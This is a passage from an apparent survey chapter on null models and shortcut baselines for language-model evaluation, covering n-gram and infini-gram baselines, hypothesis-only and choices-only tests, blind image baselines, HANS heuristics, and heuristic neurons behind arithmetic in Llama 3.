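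Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also report an "oracle" score, which counts a pair as right if either of two 5-gram models got it right. The oracle scores 83.4% on Zorro, higher than BabyBERTa, but no real system could achieve this without knowing which model to trust. Two models guessing independently at random would score 75% by the same measure. If the two 5-gram models made unrelated errors, their combined score would be about 84.5%, so the oracle score adds little information beyond their individual scores.

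Their hand-written rules, one simple rule for each set, did even better, scoring 84% on BLiMP and 94% on Zorro. One Zorro set on sentence structure requires only choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". Another requires choosing the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer". These scores show that much of each benchmark can be solved without any grammatical structure, and that rules about word position can reach GPT-2's 81.5% on BLiMP. They don't show that a network would discover the same rules, because the people who wrote the rules knew the answers.

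A null model can still match a neural network on sentences written by linguists, which are more varied than templates. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues made 2,391 pairs from examples in a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook. After they corrected a trigram model's scores for sentence length and word frequency, it matched the BabyBERTa networks on these pairs. However, the trigram model had trained on 100 million words, about 20 times as many as the BabyBERTa network that was trained on speech to children.

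*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares published results for small networks trained on up to 100 million words, roughly what a person hears by adolescence. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The 10-million-word score is about 20 points above that of the original 5-gram model, which was trained on about 300 times as much text. Short word sequences therefore don't explain GPT-BERT's average, although the hand-written rules would come close to it.

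Models with high BLiMP scores still do poorly on the construction in the bigram dispute. Small GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on a newer benchmark's question-formation items, whether they had trained on 10 million or 50 million words. In a separate test of whether models tend to follow rules about word order or sentence structure, most entries to a 2023 competition tended to follow word order. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children rather than on text such as Wikipedia. They conclude that results from these small models neither refute nor confirm the poverty of the stimulus. This is weak evidence about today's large models, whose training data contain far more examples of every construction.

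Some newer benchmarks are published with n-gram scores. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers several languages and tests words such as "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar nearby. Its n-gram models average 63.2%, where chance is 50%. In Persian they score below chance, partly because the negation is a prefix on another word, so word counts don't capture it. How a null model divides text into units can therefore matter as much as the length of its context.

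### Contexts of any length

For a long time, n rarely exceeded 5 because the tables of counts became too large. A 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by replacing the table with an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a sequence are then next to each other in the index, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last.

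To predict a token, infini-gram finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the training text, and counts which tokens followed it. If the last 15 tokens occur somewhere but the last 16 do not, it uses the 15. Unlike ordinary backoff, it does not shorten the context further when a particular next word never follows that context in the training text. It is a cross between an n-gram model and the lookup tables of the previous section.

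Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on documents from the Pile, a large text collection, and took its counts from 360 billion tokens of the same collection. They first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, because otherwise the program could have copied the rest of the document. Infini-gram gave the correct next token more than half of the probability in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When infini-gram matched at least 15 tokens, its figure rose above 75%.

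Much of this success comes from finishing long words, common phrases and names. After "educated at Tr", for instance, the model correctly continued with "inity College". It was worse at facts, such as which name should come next. A large share of a network's accuracy in predicting ordinary text therefore requires no grammar or knowledge of the world, and a 5-gram model's 29% accuracy is well below that share.

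A similar score would not show that a network works in the same way as an n-gram model, because the two can do well on different tokens. Infini-gram, an n-gram model, correctly predicted more than 20% of the tokens to which Llama 2, a 2023 network with up to 70 billion parameters, gave very low probabilities.

### Choosing the best rule afterwards

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how often some n-gram rule makes the same prediction as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The rules use up to seven preceding tokens, and each token can stay, disappear or become a wildcard that matches anything. There are 378 different rules of this kind. After "Roxy loved to", for example, the transformer's top prediction was "play". So was that of a rule that looked in the training text for a full stop, any token and then "loved to", and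 counted what followed. (The story actually continued with "climb".)

Nguyen ran the comparison on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and on Wikipedia. The transformers had 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top prediction. They did for 79% of TinyStories tokens and 68% of Wikipedia tokens.

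The rule behind these percentages is chosen after seeing the transformer's answer. No n-gram model could do that, so the percentages are not the score of a null model. The table shows how much the choice contributes to them.

| Rules to choose from | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No choice: always the longest match, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Any number of the most recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
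| The same, with some tokens left out | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, with wildcards as well | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the top row describes a predictor someone could run in advance. More than 20 points of each headline figure come from picking the best rule afterwards. Some of those points may reflect a real effect, if the transformer switches between rules according to context. But with 378 rules to choose from, some of the agreement must be due to chance.

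Nguyen says that the rules describe the transformer's predictions but do not explain them, because the method does not determine which rule will fit next. He also considers an extreme list with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting that word. Some rule would then agree with the transformer every time. To show that his rules do better, he measures the distance between a rule's full set of probabilities and the transformer's, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With seven tokens of context, the average distance to the best rule is 0.27 on TinyStories. A one-word rule would be at least 0.5 away whenever the transformer gave two words about equal probability. This rules out the trivial explanation, but the 0.27 depends on choosing the best rule after the transformer has made its prediction. The distance for the fixed rule in the top row is 0.47.

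### N-gram phases in training

Nguyen found that the transformer's predictions moved towards rules with short contexts early in training. They later moved away from those rules while still getting closer to rules with contexts of six or seven tokens.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a similar sequence in 1,418 snapshots of language models at different stages of training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included two types of network besides transformers. Michaelov and colleagues tested them on natural sentences that did not occur in the training data. For each snapshot, they tried to predict the model's probability for each word from three simple measures: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its static word embedding (a fixed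 list of numbers for each word) is to those of the words before it.

In the first phase, the models' predictions increasingly followed word frequency. In the second, the influence of frequency fell and that of 5-gram probability rose. In the third, both levelled off. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but after the first 128 training steps it stayed at or above 50% in every model.

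A model with perfect knowledge of English would also give high probabilities to common words and familiar phrases, because those are likely to come next, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of a mature model's ability is n-gram statistics. The unexplained half isn't necessarily grammar, since it could include longer sequences or other shallow cues that the three measures leave out.

The largest models began to improve on standard benchmarks while the simple measures explained less and less of their behaviour. An n-gram null model is therefore especially important for claims about small networks or early training, where it accounts for most of what the network does.

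### Counting within the prompt

All the n-gram models so far took their counts from training data. A language model can also learn patterns from its prompt, without any change to its parameters, and researchers often cite this in-context learning as evidence that a model can work out new rules. Because such a pattern may be new to the model, the right null model here takes its counts from the prompt instead of the training data.

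*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with invented languages. Each language came from a randomly generated machine with up to 12 states, in which the current state determines which symbols may come next. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the network had to continue them. The test languages did not appear in training, so storing training sequences did not help.

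Transformers did well on this task, and with enough training they predicted the next symbol better than plain n-gram models that counted within the prompt. This doesn't necessarily mean they had inferred the hidden machine. Akyürek and colleagues found that a large transformer's predictions were closer to those of a 3-gram model (a distance of 0.21 on the same 0-to-1 scale) than to the true probabilities (0.36). Its predictions were closest (0.16) to those of a small network that received only n-gram frequencies from the prompt and learned how to weight them.

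One transformer contained a component that appears to do n-gram counting. It located earlier places in the prompt where the last two symbols had occurred together and picked out the symbols that followed. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer version of this mechanism can also use partial matches, giving more weight to earlier contexts that share more symbols with the current one. With a special marker at the start of the text, the mechanism can also reproduce add-k smoothing. An n-gram count without smoothing or partial matches is therefore too weak a null model for in-context learning.

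## Could the test be passed from part of each question?

Unlike an n-gram model, a partial-input baseline can use patterns of any length, but it lacks an essential part of each question.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual way to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers choose which part of each example to keep, remove the rest from the training and test sets, train a new classifier on the shortened training set and run it on the shortened test set. With a large language model, they can skip the training and prompt the model with the shortened questions. They then compare the score with that of a system that always gives the most common answer. A higher score means that the remaining part contains information about the answer.

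### Judging a conclusion without its premise

Researchers first used this null model widely on natural language inference (NLI), the task of saying whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The question makes no sense without the premise. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false (neutral).

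The Stanford dataset SNLI has about 570,000 such pairs. Its makers showed photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the same guessing strategy would have scored about 35%.

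In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version on ten datasets. It beat the commonest answer on six of them:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Commonest answer | Hypothesis only | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one per label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 35 |
| SPR | Templates about people and things in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21 |
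| MultiNLI | Workers wrote one per label | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20 |
| SciTail | Answers to school science questions | 60.0% | 66.6% | 7 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5 |
| FN+ | Automatic replacement of words | 57.5% | 61.1% | 4 |

The best system on SNLI at the time scored 89.3%, which is 55 points higher than always giving the most common answer but only 20 points higher than a classifier that was not given the premise. On SPR, the hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published system, which had scored 80.6% with the premise.

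To find the cues, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word appeared with each label. In their SNLI sample, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". Workers had evidently found that the quickest way to contradict a caption about an activity was to say the person was sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones tended to be longer and to add a reason or purpose. The dogs example above, which comes from the workers' instructions, uses general words in its entailed hypothesis and adds a purpose in its neutral one, so the instructions may have taught workers to do the same. Most of these cues are rare, so the 67% comes from many of them combined.

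The other datasets contained different cues. In FN+, automatic word replacement often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", and those were usually not entailed. In SPR, the question is whether a participant in an event had a property such as being sentient. A classifier that has learned something about experts and campaigns can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, since knowing such facts is part of understanding language. A high partial-input score therefore shows that the removed part was unnecessary, but not that the remaining part contained only crude cues.

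Language models leave the same kind of cues when they write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers then scored 86% on Mistral's sentences, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Reading the items one by one would not have revealed the problem, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of the labels when they checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand.

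### When the baseline fails

On the other four datasets, Poliak and colleagues' classifier did no better than the commonest answer. It is tempting to conclude that those datasets are free of shortcuts, but Feng and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow. They hid the label of each SNLI pair in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
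|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels equally often, so neither the code word nor the label alone reveals anything about the correct answer. A classifier that receives both can get every item right by learning nine combinations, without understanding the sentences.

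They found a milder case in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the new version solved 15% of the items the first had failed. One such item had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". The combination suggests a contradiction because people in captions who look at a camera are usually smiling. A baseline that sees only one of the two sentences could not find this pattern.

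A partial-input score is also only a lower limit on how well the answer can be predicted from that part of the question, because a better classifier might score higher. For SNLI, the score has risen only from 67% with word counts in 2018 to about 70% with much larger networks. On multiple-choice tests, scores vary much more between baselines.

### Choosing an answer without the question

A choices-only baseline answers a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. The simplest one picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) reports that this method scores 28.1% on an Indian medical entrance exam, where guessing scores 25.0%.

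Trained classifiers do far better on some benchmarks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test and tested it on the other half.

| Benchmark | Content | Chance | Options only |
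|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | A corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | University questions about images | 10% | 51% |

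MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which was meant to make it harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added wrong options, and wrong options from a different author can be easy to tell apart from the rest. The gain over chance rose from 14 points on MMLU to 31 on MMLU-Pro.

The classifier got 51% on MMMU-Pro without seeing the image or the question, but duplicated questions may have inflated this score. Chandak and colleagues pooled two subsets of the benchmark that present the same questions in different formats. If a random split put one version of a question in the training half and the other in the test half, a lookup table could have answered the test version. With about half of the test questions duplicated this way, a table that guessed on the rest would score about 55%. Keeping both versions in the same half would rule this out.

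A low score from a prompted baseline can be misleading, because a trained one may score higher. GoldenSwag's makers selected its questions partly to make them harder to answer from the options alone, and prompted models do score lower on it than on HellaSwag. After training, however, the classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. Likewise, when Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B without training it, it got only 23% on MMLU-Pro, 18 points less than the trained version.

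These scores don't show how a model found the answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and answer that question. The second method uses much of the knowledge that the test was supposed to measure.

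BenchMarker tries to separate the two. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. If the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, BenchMarker records a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the apparent share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. (Chandak and colleagues also reported 83%, but they used a different version and a trained classifier, so the match is a coincidence.) HellaSwag had one of the highest rates among the 12 benchmarks tested, at 31%, and MMLU had 12%.

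The 6% may be too low. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items on the web, and a model that has memorised an item could reproduce the question from its options. The program would then count memorisation as legitimate inference. It is also imperfect at judging whether two questions match, agreeing with humans 82% of the time.

*BenchMarker* nevertheless makes a good case against treating every choices-only success as a trick. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) supports this view. It found that when models had only the options, shallow cues in their written reasoning were associated with wrong answers rather than right ones. The models also recalled facts and tried to reconstruct the question. But whether these strategies are harmless depends on the claim being tested. Reconstructing a chemistry question may be good evidence that a model knows some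 chemistry, whereas if the claim is that the model can read a diagram, any success without the diagram counts against the test.

### Answering without the image

Tests of image understanding usually include a blind baseline, which receives the question and options but no image. *MIRAGE* (2026) defines the mirage-score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Leading models scored above one half on the main benchmarks, so adding the images accounted for less than half of their accuracy.

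That ratio gives models credit for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts chance from both scores first:

blind retention = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

For example, if a model scores 48% with the image and 40% without it, the simple ratio is 0.83. If chance is 37%, the model scores 11 points above chance with the image and 3 without it, so the corrected ratio is 0.27. The benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse had similar simple ratios, 0.83 and 0.85, but their corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the image matters much more on BLINK.

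Repeating the test also helps to identify guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model answered 67 of 522 questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 4 correctly every time. Tossing a coin three times for each of 77 yes-or-no questions would answer about 67 correctly at least once and about 10 every time, so the results show no sign of a large group of questions that the model could reliably answer blind.

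Some researchers remove several parts in turn. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four prompts: the full question, the image with the options, the question with the options, and the options alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, tests models once without the image and once without the question. Comparing the conditions can show whether a high score without the image comes from the wording of the question or from the options alone.

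### Training on the test set

A prompted blind model shows what that model can already answer without the image, but not what another could learn from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for those patterns before releasing a test. Their method has five steps:

1. Remove the images and keep the text of the questions and options.
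2. Divide the questions at random into five groups.
3. Train a language model on four groups, including the correct answers, and test it on the fifth. Repeat this until each group has been the test group once, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time.
4. Give each question a bias score. For multiple choice, this is the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer was.
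5. Rewrite questions with high scores, balance the answers or remove the questions, then run the whole procedure again, because each change can create new patterns.

Each copy of the model is tested only on questions it wasn't trained on, so it can't store their answers. Brown and colleagues compared Qwen2-7B's average scores before and after training. The difference measures what the model learned from the test's text, separately from what it already knew.

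| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench: space and distance in videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench: counting, depth and position in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMMU: university-level questions with images | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate most of their questions from templates, which makes regularities likely. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of its 42.

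Training hardly helped on MMMU when measured by probability, but it added 5.4 points of accuracy, so the test is not completely free of learnable patterns. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in earlier training, which removing repetitive answers would not fix. VSI-Bench had a different problem, most of which a prompted blind test would have missed.

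These patterns can make it seem that a network has learned to see better. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video as input, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. From the first result alone, one might have concluded that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

Brown and colleagues made a revised version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by removing 54% of the questions with hand-written filters. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. Automatic removal by bias score widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7. The blind score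 of 32.0 is still well above the untrained model's 20.3. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their diagnosis on the revised test.

Random groups can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test sets. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions in the same group, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain does not depend on recognising the room.

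### Does the network use the shortcut?

These baselines show that a shortcut exists, but not whether a network uses it when given the whole question. Researchers have disagreed about that since the first NLI results.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks given the whole question scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a system that always followed the classifier would get none of the hard items right, and one that guessed between the other two labels would get about half. The network must therefore have learned something more than those cues, and some of the hard items may be difficult for other reasons.

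In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly. They rewrote the premises of items that a shallow classifier had answered correctly, so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the girl's location in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A network that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

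Srikanth and Rudinger had trained RoBERTa on the ordinary data, and it got an average of 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right. It did best on items changed from contradiction to entailment (90%) and worst on those changed from neutral to entailment (42%). They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", because they show that a network might be ignoring the premise but not that it is. The results support this, although the 42% suggests that the cues still had some influence.

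Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the same idea to multiple choice. They assembled 820 questions in pairs with identical options but different right answers. For example, if the options are "the sun" and "the rain", the right answer is "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A system that ignores the question gets exactly one of each pair right, or 50%. Twelve language models ranked in almost the same order on these questions as on the original benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models ranked highly mainly by using shortcuts based on the options alone.

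Stable rankings can't rule out a shortcut that all the models use to a similar extent. This limitation also applies to *BenchMarker*'s finding that removing items with shortcuts left the order of ten newer models unchanged. Measuring how much any one model depends on the question requires comparing its accuracy on the paired items with 50%.

A broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), found that the answer depends on the dataset. It took pairs that a network had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from an unrelated pair. The right label is then almost always neutral, so a network that uses the premise should change its answer. On RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, networks changed at least 97% of their answers. On MultiNLI, twelve networks changed only 47% to 82%,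 so they often kept a label that the new premise did not support. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, partial-input classifiers did very well, yet networks given the full input changed more than 97% of their answers.

Two networks can have the same accuracy, and the same margin over the hypothesis-only baseline, even though one uses the premise much more consistently. Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large with additional mismatched pairs labelled as neutral. The share of answers it changed on MultiNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the normal test stayed at 89.3%.

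A network can also pass the swapping test without reasoning from the premise. Elazar and colleagues point out that a network relying on shared words would do well, because unrelated sentences have few words in common. This shortcut uses both sentences, so no partial-input baseline can detect it.

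## Could a rule of thumb give the right answers?

To test for a shortcut that draws on the whole question, such as judging two sentences by the words they share, researchers have to guess what it is and write it down. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write the heuristic as a program that receives the same input as the network and gives an answer.
2. Run the program on the test and measure how often it agrees with the true rule. That percentage is the heuristic's score as a null model.
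3. Build a diagnostic set, on which the heuristic and the true rule disagree, along with a matching set of items on which they agree.

The matching set is included because a network might do well on the diagnostic set simply because it prefers the opposite answer. Some sets of altered mathematics problems are also diagnostic sets, since the change makes a familiar method give the wrong result.

### Three heuristics for inference

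McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, followed this procedure for natural language inference. They suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats material from the premise. They defined three versions of this heuristic and counted the training pairs that supported each one and the pairs that contradicted it.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis… | Example where it fails | Training pairs for and against | Agreement |
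|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 95% |

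Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. Together they apply to under 1% of the training pairs, too few to produce a high MultiNLI score. But where they apply, they are right about nine times in ten, so training does little to correct a network that uses them. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against them, because 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" / "I care". A network could handle those with an extra rule of thumb about negation.

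McCoy and colleagues then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Any noun in the vocabulary can plausibly go with any verb, so a network cannot reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. If a pair depends on how a verb is used, that verb occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction.

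Four networks that did well on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost perfect on pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% on pairs where they give the wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%. BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor", but none right on pairs that swap subject and object, like "The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge". Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the errors.

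The overall HANS score is easy to misread, because a system that always follows the heuristics gets 50%, the same as one that guesses. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT ten times and got an average of 52%. BERT answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs, so it must have got about 97% of the entailed pairs right and about 7% of the others, whereas guessing would get about half of each right.

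Models with similar MultiNLI scores can score very differently on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a program that discovers shortcuts automatically. In its tests, an ordinary BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap heuristic. After training designed to discount the shortcuts the program had found, BERT scored 83.7% on MultiNLI and 54.3% on the same HANS pairs. The new HANS score varied widely between runs and is close to what guessing would give, but BERT was no longer simply following the heuristic.

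### Later models on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models on HANS items without worked examples in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* In each cell below, the first figure is for entailed pairs and the second is for pairs that are not entailed, where the heuristic fails.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
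| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |

GPT-4 mostly avoided the lexical overlap heuristic but still made many errors on examples that test the other two. Llama 2 13B behaved much like the networks of 2019. Mistral 7B scored close to GPT-4 on the diagnostic half, but it missed about half of the entailed pairs, so much of its apparent success came from a tendency to answer "no".

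Worked examples in the prompt can make a model rely more on a heuristic. When Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B three examples from MultiNLI, its scores on the diagnostic pairs fell from 35–54% to below 4%, while its scores on entailed pairs rose to almost 100%. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Lost in Inference* that examples greatly improved the HANS scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. They took the examples from each benchmark's own data, which may have shown the models what HANS was testing. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because they found almost no overlap with HANS in the training data of two models they had built themselves.

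Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MultiNLI score to 75%. They attribute the HANS gain to the graphs exaggerating small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o more likely to reject an entailment. A model can therefore score higher on a diagnostic set by acquiring a second bias.

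These models are more than two years old, and developers rarely report inference scores for new ones. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides more recent evidence from test items with all the nouns deleted. Seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, for which people had written hypotheses to fool strong models.

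The models might have recognised the damaged MultiNLI items from training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items with premises written after 1 September 2026. After the experimenters removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on new items in MultiNLI's style than on new items written to avoid its usual cues. This advantage reversed when they removed function words, such as "not", which carry many of those cues. Use of the cues can explain this pattern, unlike memory of the training items, but the pattern doesn't show that the models depend on the cues when the nouns are present.

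The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

A single heuristic fails wherever it has exceptions, but a large collection of heuristics can be accurate if each one only has to narrow down the possible answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such a collection in four language models, including Llama 3 8B, by studying how they complete prompts like "226 − 68 =".

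They first located the parts of the network that do the arithmetic, using a method called activation patching. They ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original problem while replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If 158 became less probable or 38 more probable, that component mattered.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the model's performance depended mainly on a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the prompt, and most of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. When they replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the remaining circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. They measured performance by how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, using only problems it had originally got right.

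In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more probable as answers. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. A matching program assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic.

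The neuron for answers from 150 to 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, so it is far more general than an entry in a lookup table. But it can't distinguish 158 from 159. The exact answer comes from adding up the effects of many such neurons. As a simplified example, suppose one rule raises the score of answers from 150 to 180, another the score of answers ending in 8, and a third the score of answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three.

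Switching off the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. This is good evidence that the network uses the heuristics. However, the 96% describes the whole circuit, whatever its parts compute, and the 91% is a share of neurons, so neither figure is the share of correct answers that the heuristics explain. Nikankin and colleagues also picked out the categories by eye, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern to qualify.

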